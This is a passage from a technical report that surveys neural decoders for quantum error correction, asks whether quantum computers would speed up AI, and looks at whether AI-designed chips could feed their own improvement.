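ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

where p is the probability of that error. Unlikely errors have large weights. The decoder then joins all the events into pairs, or links them to the edge of the grid, with the smallest possible total weight. For the uneven three-qubit example, the weight is 6.9 for an error on qubit 1 and 2.2 for each of the others. Two errors together weigh 4.4, so matching correctly picks the double error.

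Matching is fast, but it makes approximations. The basic version treats bit flips and phase flips as unrelated, although a single fault can cause both. An improved version, correlated matching, uses evidence about one kind of flip to adjust the weights for the other. Matching also looks for the single most likely set of errors, which doesn't always give the best guess about whether the stored data flipped. If one set with a probability of 3% means the data flipped, and two other sets with 2% each mean it didn't, matching picks the first. But it's more likely that the data didn't flip, because the other two sets add up to 4%.

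Tensor-network decoders add up the probabilities of all the sets of errors that lead to each answer. They are very accurate but too slow for large codes. Both methods also need a description of the noise, and some of the worst effects don't fit the usual descriptions. In leakage, a qubit jumps to an energy level above the 1 state and can stay there for many rounds. In cross-talk, qubits disturb one another, sometimes over long distances.

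### AlphaQubit

*Learning high-accuracy error decoding for quantum processors* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaQubit, a neural decoder from Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team. AlphaQubit keeps a list of numbers for each check and updates all the lists after every round. The update uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so the list for one check can take in information from every other check. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries these lists from round to round as a memory of the syndrome so far. At the end it gives the probability that the stored data has flipped.

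Most decoders receive a 0 or a 1 for each measured qubit, even when the microwave signal behind it was borderline. AlphaQubit can instead receive the probabilities, based on that signal, that the qubit was 1 and that it had leaked. In simulations of future processors, both AlphaQubit and correlated matching did worse without this extra information.

Because experimental data is scarce, Bausch and colleagues first trained the network on up to two billion simulated examples, then fine-tuned it on real runs of the Sycamore processor. For each arrangement of the code, they used 325,000 runs for fine-tuning and validation and kept an equal number for the final test. The table gives the logical error per round in that test.

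| Decoder | Distance 3 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor network | 3.03% | 2.92% |
| AlphaQubit | 2.90% | 2.75% |

AlphaQubit made about 4% fewer errors than the tensor network at distance 3 and 6% fewer at distance 5. The matching decoders did worse than both, and AlphaQubit made about 30% fewer errors than correlated matching, according to Google's announcement. About half of its small lead over the tensor network at distance 5 came from averaging the answers of 20 separately trained networks. Before fine-tuning on real data, AlphaQubit only equalled the tensor network when both used the same noise model, so the rest of the gain came from the real data.

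Sycamore's qubits were barely good enough for error correction. Even with AlphaQubit, going from distance 3 to distance 5 cut the error rate by only 5%, a suppression factor of 1.06. Bausch and colleagues therefore tested larger codes on simulated data with leakage and cross-talk. Up to distance 11, correlated matching made 1.25 to 1.4 times as many errors as AlphaQubit, even when the matching decoder also used the raw signals.

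AlphaQubit's probabilities are also reliable. When it gives an 80% chance of an error, there is one about 80% of the time. In simulations at distance 11, discarding the 0.2% of runs it was least certain about cut the error rate by a factor of about 20. Discarding runs is useful in procedures that prepare special quantum states and can start again after a doubtful attempt.

### What a better decoder saves in qubits

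Google used a fine-tuned neural decoder of this kind for its 2024 results on Willow, the successor to Sycamore. The logical error rate at distance 7 was 0.143% per cycle, with a suppression factor of 2.14. A combination of improved matching decoders gave 0.171% and 2.04 on the same data. The distance-7 error rate has fallen since then.

Suppose an engineer wants an error rate of one in a million per cycle. If the suppression factor stays the same as the code grows, the error rate at distance d is

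0.143% ÷ 2.14<sup>(d − 7)/2</sup>

At distance 25 this gives a logical error rate of 1.5 in a million, which is too high. At distance 27 the rate is 0.7 in a million, so the logical qubit needs 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits. With a suppression factor of 2.25, the rate at distance 25 would be 0.97 in a million, and 1,249 qubits would be enough, about 14% fewer.

The 2.25 comes from Google's simulation of Willow, not from a better decoder. The same calculation for the matching decoder starts from 0.171%, divides by 2.04 at each step, and gives a distance of 29, or 1,681 qubits. The neural decoder therefore needs 224 fewer qubits, a reduction of about 13%.

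Better qubits would reduce the qubit count by far more than the decoder's 13%. Under the rule for logical errors given earlier, halving the physical error rate would double the suppression factor to 4.28 and cut the distance-7 error rate by a factor of 16. A logical error rate of one in a million would then require only distance 15, or 449 qubits. Real processors do somewhat worse than the rule predicts, but not by enough to change this comparison.

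### The backlog problem

Google ran its neural decoder after the Willow experiment had finished. The decoder took 24 microseconds per cycle, while the processor took 1.1. This lag matters during a computation because some logical gates depend on earlier results, and the computer can't choose the right operation until the decoder has finished. When the computer only stores data, software can work out the corrections at the end.

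If the decoder is slower than the processor, the delays grow exponentially. Suppose each round takes 1 microsecond and the decoder needs 1.5 microseconds to process it. While the decoder works through the rounds before one of these gates, the processor produces 1.5 times as many new ones. The decoder must finish those before the next gate, so each wait is 1.5 times as long as the last. If the first wait is 10 microseconds, the wait 50 gates later is about 1.8 hours.

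A useful decoder must therefore process rounds as fast as they arrive (throughput) and answer soon after the last measurement (low latency). Latency limits how fast the computer can run gates that depend on the decoder (*Beyond NISQ*, 2025). A common estimate of what it would take to break 2,048-bit RSA encryption assumes a delay of 10 microseconds.

Throughput is the easier problem, since engineers can split the rounds into overlapping windows and decode several windows at once. The original AlphaQubit gives a single answer for the whole experiment, so it can't work this way. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) describes a neural decoder trained to decode windows separately and give answers that fit together.

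Conventional decoders reached real-time speed before neural ones. In *Demonstrating real-time and low-latency quantum error correction with superconducting qubits*, Caune, Skoric and colleagues (2024), from the companies Riverlane and Rigetti, put a decoder on an FPGA inside the control electronics of a superconducting processor. It groups nearby detection events into clusters and is as accurate as union-find, a fast method that is usually less accurate than matching. In an eight-qubit experiment, it took 0.44 to 0.79 microseconds per round. The full response for nine rounds took 9.6 microseconds, with 6.5 for decoding and 3.1 for communication.

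The FPGA decoder's error rates in that experiment were similar to those of matching. For 25 rounds, it gave the wrong answer 20.5% of the time. Matching that also used the raw readout signals and a noise model fitted to the device was wrong less often, at 17.6%, but Caune and colleagues ran it after the experiment. These error rates are very high because the processor wasn't designed for repeated measurements, so the experiment is mainly evidence about speed.

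Google also ran a matching decoder in real time on a distance-5 code, using a specialised workstation. It kept up for a million cycles, with an average latency of 63 microseconds. Its logical error rate was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% for the neural decoder working on the same data afterwards. Caune and colleagues warn against comparing their 9.6 microseconds directly with Google's 63, because their experiment used fewer qubits but had more noise.

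### AlphaQubit 2

Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) introduced AlphaQubit 2 in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*. The original AlphaQubit had to finish its transformer calculation for one round before it could start the next. AlphaQubit 2 does only a small calculation round by round, so its transformer layers can process many rounds in parallel. It also compresses up to six rounds into one step without losing accuracy.

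Senior and colleagues built two versions of their decoder. The full version has 32 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On simulated data with somewhat less noise than today's hardware, it reached 7.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> errors per cycle at distance 23, close to the best conventional decoders, which are much slower. It takes about 30 microseconds per cycle at that distance, which is fast enough for computers made of trapped ions or neutral atoms, whose cycles last about a millisecond, but far too slow for superconducting ones.

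The smaller, real-time version takes less than a microsecond per cycle up to distance 11 on Google's Trillium TPUs, which any cloud customer can rent. At distance 11 it makes 3.7 errors per million cycles, compared with 1.9 for the full version, but it is still more accurate than matching decoders of the same speed. At distance 23 it would take 6 microseconds per cycle, and Senior and colleagues found it too weak to be useful there.

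The real-time version also made fewer errors on the recorded Willow data than the best conventional decoder Google had tried. Recorded data are better evidence than a simulation, but the network wasn't connected to the processor. In tests with a simulated clock, latency was below 500 microseconds in all but a small fraction of runs. Google has solved the throughput problem up to distance 11 but not the latency problem, as Senior and colleagues acknowledge.

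Colour codes arrange the qubits in a triangle of hexagons. They make some logical operations simpler and may need fewer qubits, but a single flip can trigger three checks, so ordinary matching doesn't apply. In Google's colour-code experiments, an adapted AlphaQubit was about three times slower than Chromobius, the fastest conventional decoder for these codes, and 300 times faster than a highly accurate conventional decoder, according to *Scaling and logic in the color code on a superconducting quantum processor* (2024).

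AlphaQubit 2 decodes the colour code in real time up to distance 9, while Chromobius does so only at distance 3 and makes more errors. The full version of AlphaQubit 2 reached 8.0 × 10<sup>−11</sup> errors per cycle at distance 27. Senior and colleagues compared its results with an ideal line extrapolated from only two points, at distances 5 and 7, because the most accurate conventional decoder was too slow to test at larger distances. The network matched the line up to distance 23 and then performed worse.

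### Codes that store more data

At distance 12, a surface code needs 287 physical qubits for one logical qubit. The Gross code has the same distance but stores 12 logical qubits in 144 data qubits and 144 measure qubits, one for each check, or 24 physical qubits per logical qubit. It is a quantum low-density parity-check code, in which each check involves only a few qubits, though these may be far apart on the chip. Such codes are harder to build because of the long connections, and they are also harder to decode.

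Matching doesn't work directly on these codes, because one error can trigger more than two checks. The standard alternative is belief propagation, which repeatedly passes estimates of where the errors are between checks and qubits. In quantum codes, several sets of errors often explain a syndrome equally well, and the estimates can then oscillate without settling. A newer version called Relay adds a memory of earlier estimates to prevent this.

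*Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) describes Cascade, a neural decoder that learns its own rules for exchanging this information. Cascade is a convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation at every position, so it suits codes whose checks follow a repeating pattern. Each layer combines information from a check's neighbours in space and time, and the network has roughly as many layers as the code distance, so information can cross the whole code.

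In simulations with a physical error rate of 0.1%, Cascade made about 17 times fewer errors than Relay on the Gross code, and about 4,000 times fewer than an older form of belief propagation. Its accuracy was similar to that of Tesseract, a nearly optimal decoder that can take up to a second per experiment. Cascade takes about 40 microseconds per cycle on one Nvidia H200 GPU, which is fast enough for qubits made from atoms or ions but about 40 times too slow for superconducting qubits.

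The accurate decoder also showed that the Gross code performs better than its distance suggests. Estimates usually assume that the smallest sets of errors a code can't correct cause most failures. In this code such sets are rare and larger ones are much more numerous, so the larger ones cause most failures at moderate noise. In that range, halving the physical error rate cuts logical errors by a factor of about 2,000, compared with about 80 under the usual assumption. Earlier decoders made too many avoidable mistakes to reveal this clearly.

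Gu and colleagues also report that Cascade reaches one error in a billion on the surface code at distance 15, where basic matching needs distance 19. This would save about 40% of the physical qubits. The saving over correlated matching would be only about 7%, because the number of qubits needed is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (ln Λ)², where Λ is the suppression factor. In these simulations, Λ was 5.0 for basic matching, 7.8 for correlated matching and 8.4 for Cascade.

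### Neural decoders on dedicated chips

GPUs and TPUs are built to process large batches of data, and moving data in and out of them causes delays. An FPGA can sit inside the control electronics and give every part of a network its own circuit, but the FPGA's limited size restricts how large the network can be.

In *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (May 2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues ran a small neural decoder live on a superconducting processor in Shenzhen, using a distance-3 code with 17 qubits. Decoding took 124 nanoseconds, and the whole loop from the end of the measurement to the start of the correcting pulse took 550 nanoseconds, well within the 1.25-microsecond cycle. The logical error rate was 6.9% per round, compared with 7.2% for matching done afterwards. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points, so the two methods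 are effectively tied. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach would fit on the best current FPGAs up to about distance 13.

Rapids goes further in distance, though only in simulation. Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) describe it in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*, published in November. They started from Cascade, which at distance 19 would have needed about 50 times the multiplication units of a large AMD FPGA. They made three main changes:

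- They process each of the network's 64 channels separately in the convolutions. At each position this takes 27 × 64 = 1,728 multiplications, while mixing all the channels would take 27 × 64² = 110,592. A cheaper step then mixes the channels.
- They store many of the network's numbers as 4-bit integers, so the FPGA can replace multiplication with shifts and additions. To multiply by 5, for example, it shifts a number by two places, which makes it four times as large, and adds the original.
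- They trained the network with this coarse arithmetic already in place, which preserved most of its accuracy.

The resulting decoder takes 0.94 microseconds per round at distance 19 on a single FPGA. Its latency is about 20 microseconds. Each of its 17 blocks combines information from one round before and one round after, so the network has to run for another 17 rounds after the last measurement, which takes 16 microseconds (17 × 0.94). The remaining calculation takes about 4. Splitting the work over two FPGAs cuts the latency to 13 microseconds, and Jin and colleagues estimate that a custom 7-nanometre chip would cut it to 6.5. They also used the AI model Claude to help write and debug the FPGA circuits.

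In simulations at distance 19, Rapids made 240 times fewer errors than union-find and nearly 10 times fewer than basic matching. To reach the same error rate, union-find would need about distance 31, which means 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 721. Union-find is the right baseline for decoders that already run in real time at this size, but it is the least accurate baseline. Assuming the suppression factor of 3.5 that Jin and colleagues measured for matching, that decoder would need distance 23, or 1,057 qubits. Rapids would then save about a third of the qubits compared with matching, rather than the 62% it saves compared with union-find.

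The table compares the real-time decoders. The delays for Caune and Yang include communication with the control electronics, while the others cover only the decoder.

| Decoder | Method | Tested on | Largest code | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caune and colleagues | Clustering, FPGA | Live processor | 8-qubit experiment | 9.6 µs |
| *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* | Matching, workstation | Live processor | Distance 5 | 63 µs |
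| Senior and colleagues | Neural network, TPU | Recorded and simulated data | Distance 11 | Under 500 µs |
| Yang and colleagues | Neural network, FPGA | Live processor | Distance 3 | 0.55 µs |
| Jin and colleagues | Neural network, FPGA | Simulated data | Distance 19 | 20 µs |

Rapids also works on the Gross code, which conventional decoders can already decode in real time. According to *Real-time decoding of the gross code memory with FPGAs* (2025), a version of Relay needs 24 nanoseconds for each exchange of estimates. The decoder usually needs about six exchanges per window, but Jin and colleagues found that one window in a thousand needs at least 383, which takes longer than the processor needs to produce the data. A neural network does the same amount of work for every syndrome. The most accurate version of Rapids made 16 times fewer errors than this Relay decoder, with a latency of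 8 microseconds on two FPGAs.

Decoders still trade accuracy for speed. On the colour code, the version of Rapids that fits on an FPGA is less accurate than the real-time AlphaQubit 2. The distance-19 decoder also draws about 250 watts, so a computer with 2,000 logical qubits would need about 500 kilowatts for decoding alone if each qubit had its own FPGA. Jin and colleagues estimate that a custom chip would draw about 10 watts per logical qubit.

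### Training and testing at larger distances

Training gets harder as codes grow, because there are more checks to interpret and a good decoder makes so few mistakes that it has little to learn from. For distance 23, Senior and colleagues trained AlphaQubit 2 on two billion simulated examples from a range of distances, starting with small codes, and then on three billion more at distance 23. Even so, its accuracy fell slightly at distances 19 and 23 when they tested it on experiments a million cycles long.

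Cascade seems to need less computation to train. The largest version, for distance 19, took about 200 hours on a single H200 GPU. Gu and colleagues trained it at a high noise level, where errors are common, and it still worked when errors were millions of times rarer. In their tests, a convolutional network was also more accurate than a transformer with the same number of layers and channels, given the same amount of training computation. Those tests used simplified noise at distance 15, so they don't show that Cascade would beat AlphaQubit 2.

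*Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), a review of the field, lists training cost and limited generalisation across noise models as the main weaknesses of neural decoders. Cascade and AlphaQubit 2 only partly address the second weakness. Both performed well when noise was stronger or weaker than in most of their training, but the type of noise was the same. Each real processor has its own mixture of leakage, cross-talk and drift, and AlphaQubit needed fine-tuning on real data to beat the tensor network decoder. Neural decoders will probably need some fine-tuning for each new processor.

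Testing is also becoming a bottleneck because logical errors are so rare. At AlphaQubit 2's best error rate, 2.5 billion simulated runs of 120 cycles each would contain only about 22 logical errors. At one error per trillion cycles, which large computations may need, those runs would probably contain none. Matching is proven to correct every set of fewer than about d/2 errors, but neural networks have no such guarantee. Gu and colleagues found no sign of a hidden weakness down to about 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> errors per cycle, but this can't rule out rarer failures.

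Simulated noise also leaves out some rare events. Google ran a distance-29 repetition code for 20 billion cycles on real hardware, and the error rate stopped falling at about 10<sup>−10</sup> per cycle. The cause was bursts of errors, about one an hour, that each hit around 30 neighbouring qubits at once and faded over some 400 microseconds. Google's team didn't know where the bursts came from. AlphaQubit 2's best simulated error rate is below 10<sup>−10</sup>, so at that level the bursts, rather than the decoder, may limit a real machine.

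## Would better quantum computers speed up AI?

Better quantum computers probably won't speed up AI much in the next decade or two. Machine learning already helps to tune qubits and decode their errors. The resulting improvements would speed up AI only if quantum computers could do work that AI needs. They should be far faster than ordinary computers at simulating molecules and breaking some codes. But nobody has shown that they can train or run a useful neural network faster when the time for error correction, data loading and readout is included.

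### Problems with large speedups

To simulate 50 interacting two-state particles exactly, an ordinary computer has to track 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) numbers, and each extra particle doubles the total. A quantum computer can represent the same system with 50 qubits, which is why chemistry and materials science are the most promising uses of quantum computers. Quantum computers could also factor large numbers exponentially faster than the best known classical methods, which would break widely used encryption.

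Most other speedups are smaller. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N unsorted ones in about √N steps, so searching a million items takes about a thousand steps. Similar quadratic speedups exist for optimisation and many machine-learning tasks. In *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications*, Babbush, King and colleagues at Google (2025) explain that algorithms with larger speedups usually come with strict conditions that commercial problems rarely meet. They still regard linking a new algorithm to a valuable practical problem as an unsolved challenge outside simulation and codebreaking.

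### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Error correction makes each quantum operation very slow. A quantum computer carries out ordinary logic mainly with the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit only if two others are both 1. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated that one such gate takes 5.5 × 30 error-correction cycles in a distance-30 surface code, or about 170 microseconds at one microsecond per cycle. A few transistors perform the same operation in well under a nanosecond.

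Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, compared a chip like Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, with an imagined quantum computer that has 10,000 logical qubits and takes only 10 microseconds per gate. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes 200 gates in a row, or 2 milliseconds, and the machine has room for 21 multipliers. It therefore manages

21 ÷ 0.002 = 10,500 multiplications per second

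The A100 manages 195 trillion, which is about 19 billion times as many.

Suppose a quantum algorithm has to evaluate some function X times, while the classical algorithm has to evaluate it X<sup>2</sup> times. The two take equally long when X is 19 billion, because the classical computer then does 19 billion times more work at 19 billion times the speed. If the function is a single multiplication, the quantum computer reaches this point after

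19 billion ÷ 10,500 = 1.8 million seconds

or about 20 days. If each evaluation takes 1,000 multiplications, break-even comes after 56 years. For a neural network with a million parameters, which needs about a million multiplications per evaluation, it comes after 56,000 years.

This comparison uses only one classical chip. The general formula from the 2020 paper is

T = t<sub>Q</sub> × (t<sub>Q</sub> × S ÷ t<sub>C</sub>)<sup>1/(d − 1)</sup>

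where T is the break-even time, t<sub>Q</sub> and t<sub>C</sub> are the quantum and classical times for one evaluation, S is the gain from running the classical algorithm in parallel, and d is 2 for a quadratic speedup, 3 for a cubic one and so on. The table applies it to simulated annealing on a problem with 512 variables, where one step takes 440 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 7 nanoseconds on one processor core. Only the quadratic speedup is realistic for this problem, and the other rows show what a larger one would be worth.

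| Speedup | One core | 1,000 times faster in parallel | A million times faster in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Faster quantum gates would help a lot, because the break-even time for a quadratic speedup falls with the square of the gate speed. Gates 100 times faster would cut that time from 880 years to 32 days. But companies already run AI on many thousands of chips in parallel, and those chips keep improving.

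Later estimates are no more encouraging. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) estimate that classical computers do about 10<sup>13</sup> times as many operations as quantum computers for the same money. At that ratio, Grover's search beats a classical search only above 10<sup>26</sup> items. It might be used to choose the settings for a training run, but the largest such search they knew of had tried several hundred combinations. Part of the gap is due to price. *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?* (2025) gives cloud prices per second of $1.30 to $1.60 for a quantum processor and about $0.001 for an Nvidia H100 GPU.

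Better algorithms can make quantum computers more useful for some problems. In *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, Incudini and Mazzola (2026) studied how to randomly sample arrangements of interacting spins, with low-energy arrangements more likely. The classical method proposes a random change, accepts or rejects it, and repeats. Earlier quantum versions used the same proposals but needed only about the square root of the classical number of steps. Incudini and Mazzola instead generate the proposals by quantum simulation, which reduces the number of steps even before the square-root speedup is applied.

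The combined speedup is roughly a sixth power, which cuts the break-even time from about 1,000 years to less than a day. That estimate assumes physical operations take 20 nanoseconds and extrapolates from small systems, with 3 to 10 spins for the classical methods. The result is good evidence that quantum speedups for sampling can be more than quadratic, but sampling spins is a very different task from training a language model.

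### Loading data and reading answers

AI also involves far more data than a quantum computer can take in quickly. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their hypothetical quantum computer could load one gigabit per second, 10,000 times less than the A100. Reading the parameters of a small language model once (8 billion 16-bit numbers) would take it about two minutes, compared with 13 milliseconds for the GPU.

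Many quantum machine-learning algorithms avoid this delay by assuming quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would let a program look up many stored numbers at once in superposition. Gundlach and colleagues warn that building reliable QRAM may be as hard as building the quantum computer itself, or impossible.

Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers*, found that the speedup for running a trained network depends on how quickly the quantum computer can access the data. Certain shallow networks get a quadratic speedup without any special memory and a quartic one with fast quantum access to the weights. With fast access to the inputs as well, the running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the input size, but it multiplies with every layer block. If each block multiplied the running time by 20, about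 the base-2 logarithm of a million, ten blocks would multiply it by about 10<sup>13</sup>.

Output is the other bottleneck. A register of 50 qubits can hold about 10<sup>15</sup> amplitudes, but measuring it yields only 50 bits and destroys the state. An algorithm can therefore prepare an answer very quickly but take far too long to output it.

### Training a neural network

The most ambitious training proposal, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, turns many steps of ordinary training into one very large system of linear equations. A quantum computer can solve such a system in time that grows with the logarithm of the system's size, if most of the coefficients are zero and several other conditions hold.

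In *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training*, Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues (2026) estimated how long this would take for 100 training steps, assuming that only 100 of the final weights matter. The first two rows of the table compare the quantum computer with a classical program that solves the same equations, and the third compares it with ordinary training.

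| What the comparison includes | Model size at break-even | Time at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the equations | 10<sup>3</sup> parameters | 10<sup>9</sup> seconds (about 30 years) |
| Also loading and readout | 10<sup>6</sup> parameters | 10<sup>19</sup> seconds |
| The whole training process | 10<sup>21</sup> parameters | over 10<sup>20</sup> seconds |

The third row describes a model a billion times larger than one with a trillion parameters, and a run hundreds of times longer than the age of the universe. Readout takes most of the time. To recover 100 weights with an error of 0.01, the quantum computer needs 100<sup>3</sup> ÷ 0.01<sup>2</sup>, or 10 billion, separate runs. Even beyond break-even, the gain is small, at most 100-fold, because an ordinary computer still has to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change each parameter, once every 100 steps.

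Wolf and colleagues used an old quantum solver because it was the only one with a full resource estimate. The running time of newer solvers depends much less on the required precision. Based on the newer solvers' scaling formulas, and ignoring constant factors, one of them might be several hundred thousand times faster, but the computation would still take more than ten million years.

Their other assumptions about speed favour the quantum computer. They allow 10 nanoseconds per logical gate, 17,000 times faster than the 170 microseconds above, and give the classical computer only a billion operations per second. They suggest that parallel hardware could cut the break-even time drastically. This hardware would have to be quantum, because the quantum runs take up nearly all of that time. Faster classical hardware would push the break-even point to larger models.

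### The case for quantum machine learning

The strongest argument that quantum computers will matter for machine learning concerns memory rather than speed. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, proved that a small quantum computer can do some learning tasks for which any classical computer given the same amount of data would need exponentially more memory. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

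Their method replaces QRAM with a stream of examples. Suppose each of N items has a label of 0 or 1. When an example with label 1 arrives, the computer rotates the phase of that item's quantum state by a small angle, πN ÷ M, where M is the total number of examples, and then discards the example. Each item turns up about M ÷ N times, so the rotations for an item with label 1 add up to roughly π, which flips the sign of its state. The computer ends up with a quantum version of the whole table of labels without having stored the table.

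In simulations, the method classified film reviews and analysed gene activity in single cells with fewer than 60 logical qubits. Standard classical methods that keep the data in memory stored about a million times as many numbers as the method used qubits. That is about 60 million numbers, or 240 megabytes, which fits on any phone.

The saving would matter only for data too large for ordinary memory, and loading that much data would be slow. Loading 10<sup>15</sup> examples one at a time, with one 10-microsecond gate each, would take more than 300 years, though Zhao and colleagues expect that many of the operations could run in parallel. They also acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory may be faster in practice. They studied linear classification, linear equations and data compression, not the training of deep networks.

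Researchers at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, added about 6,000 quantum parameters to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and reported better performance on real quantum hardware, according to Parker's *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* (2026). This would count as a quantum advantage only if the quantum parameters improved the model more than a classical addition that costs the same to run.

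In September 2026 Multiverse Computing also released a coding model that it had partly retrained on text from a hybrid quantum language model, which used a 156-qubit IBM processor. The company's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* lists several other changes made at the same time, including broader training data and shorter answers, so any improvement in the finished model is weak evidence that the quantum data helped.

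Demonstrations on error-corrected qubits are still tiny. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reported that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase had run two algorithms on logical qubits. One was HHL, the linear-equation solver behind many proposals for quantum machine learning, and the other was QAOA, an optimisation method. Their largest QAOA run used 12 logical qubits. A laptop can easily simulate 12 perfect qubits, because describing their state takes only 4,096 numbers. These runs test the hardware and don't speed up any AI workload.

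### Indirect routes

Quantum computers could still help AI by improving the chips it runs on. Wires now add more delay than logic gates on advanced chips, so better insulators and materials that conduct better at very small widths would be valuable. Quantum simulation could help researchers choose which candidates to make. The case for chip materials is less developed than the case for fusion energy, batteries and drug discovery, which are the applications Google's quantum team has studied in detail (Babbush et al., 2025).

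After simulating a material, engineers would still have to make it, fit it into a manufacturing process and build chips with it, which takes years. In Bill Dally's breakdown of Nvidia's gains over the past decade, better manufacturing processes accounted for only a small share. A quantum computer that somewhat sped up this part of progress would have a modest effect on AI.

The second route is to generate training data. A quantum computer could calculate the energies of molecules that classical methods handle badly, and a neural network could learn from the results to predict the energies of many more molecules with less computation. Babbush and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 as a threat to quantum computing. If a classical model can learn a problem from a few quantum solutions, users will eventually stop needing the quantum computer for it.

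The data would be slow to produce. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) estimates that calculations in quantum chemistry and materials science need roughly 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations. If each operation took 170 microseconds and they ran one after another, a calculation at the bottom of that range would take two days, and calculations for 1,000 molecules would take over five years on one machine. Such data would improve AI models of chemistry but wouldn't make general AI models cheaper to train.

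### What companies plan to build

IBM (2026) plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years and to deliver its first large fault-tolerant machine, Starling, in 2029. Starling should have about 200 logical qubits and run 100 million operations, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has chosen IBM for the third stage of a programme in which independent experts test companies' hardware and designs, as Gibson (2026) reports in *IBM a step closer to building a fault-tolerant quantum computer*.

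Other companies have similar dates. Microsoft expects commercially useful quantum computers by 2029 and used AI in designing its latest quantum chip, Majorana 2, according to London Mercury's *Microsoft unveils AI-designed quantum chip, eyes 2029 debut*. QuEra promises thousands of error-corrected qubits by 2029 (Mitchell, *Quantum Computing Startup QuEra Says It Will Leapfrog Everyone*, 2026). In June 2026, QuEra and Amazon's cloud division published a plan to reach fault tolerance within two years (Wheatley, *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*, 2026). These are company targets, and no machine of this size exists yet.

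Even if IBM meets its target, Starling's 100 million operations will be at most a tenth of what the chemistry calculations above need. AI workloads need far more. A language model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion multiplications for each token it writes. At 200 gates per multiplication, one token would take 1.6 trillion gates, or 16,000 times Starling's limit.

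## Can AI-designed chips speed up their own improvement?

AI-designed chips could in principle speed up their own improvement, because past chip research has produced large enough improvements to sustain such a feedback loop. But the loop would start slowly, because the published AI results concern design rather than manufacturing, and turning a finished design into large numbers of working chips takes a year or more.

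A weak version of this feedback loop already exists at Google. AlphaChip laid out parts of several TPUs, Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, and the Gemini-based AlphaEvolve has rewritten a TPU circuit. The known gains are mostly a few per cent on individual blocks of a chip, so they do little to speed up the next round of improvement. The argument that the loop could become much stronger comes mainly from Forethought, a non-profit research group.

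### Three loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider what would happen once AI does all the work of improving AI. They separate three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other programs, and the improved models do more research.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes lithography machines), so the same number of factories produces better chips.
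- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

The table gives estimates from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The last column shows the room for growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for growth |
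|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> times |
| Chip technology | Updating factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> times |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> times |

A feedback loop accelerates if each equal step in AI capability takes less time than the one before. The loops most likely to accelerate also take the longest to complete a cycle. Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, because their returns add up. This estimate is a judgement from what the group calls a rough research note, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

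Forethought expects AI to take over software research before chip research. Chip engineers' tasks are more varied, and they pass much of their knowledge from person to person, so there is less data to train on. Many of their ideas also need physical experiments. Even if AI took over both at once, software would drive most of the early progress, because training a model takes less time than making chips.

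### When a loop speeds up

Whether a loop accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two years. For chips, the output is computing power per dollar.

Suppose AI does all the research and runs on the chips it improves. When the chips become twice as good, the AI can do twice as much research per month. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Each doubling therefore takes

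2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before.

- At r = 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long.
- At r = 1, it needs twice as much research and takes the same time.
- At r = 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next four take 17, 12, 8 and 6 months at r = 2. At r = 0.5 they take 48, 96, 192 and 384 months, so the loop still produces progress, but more and more slowly.

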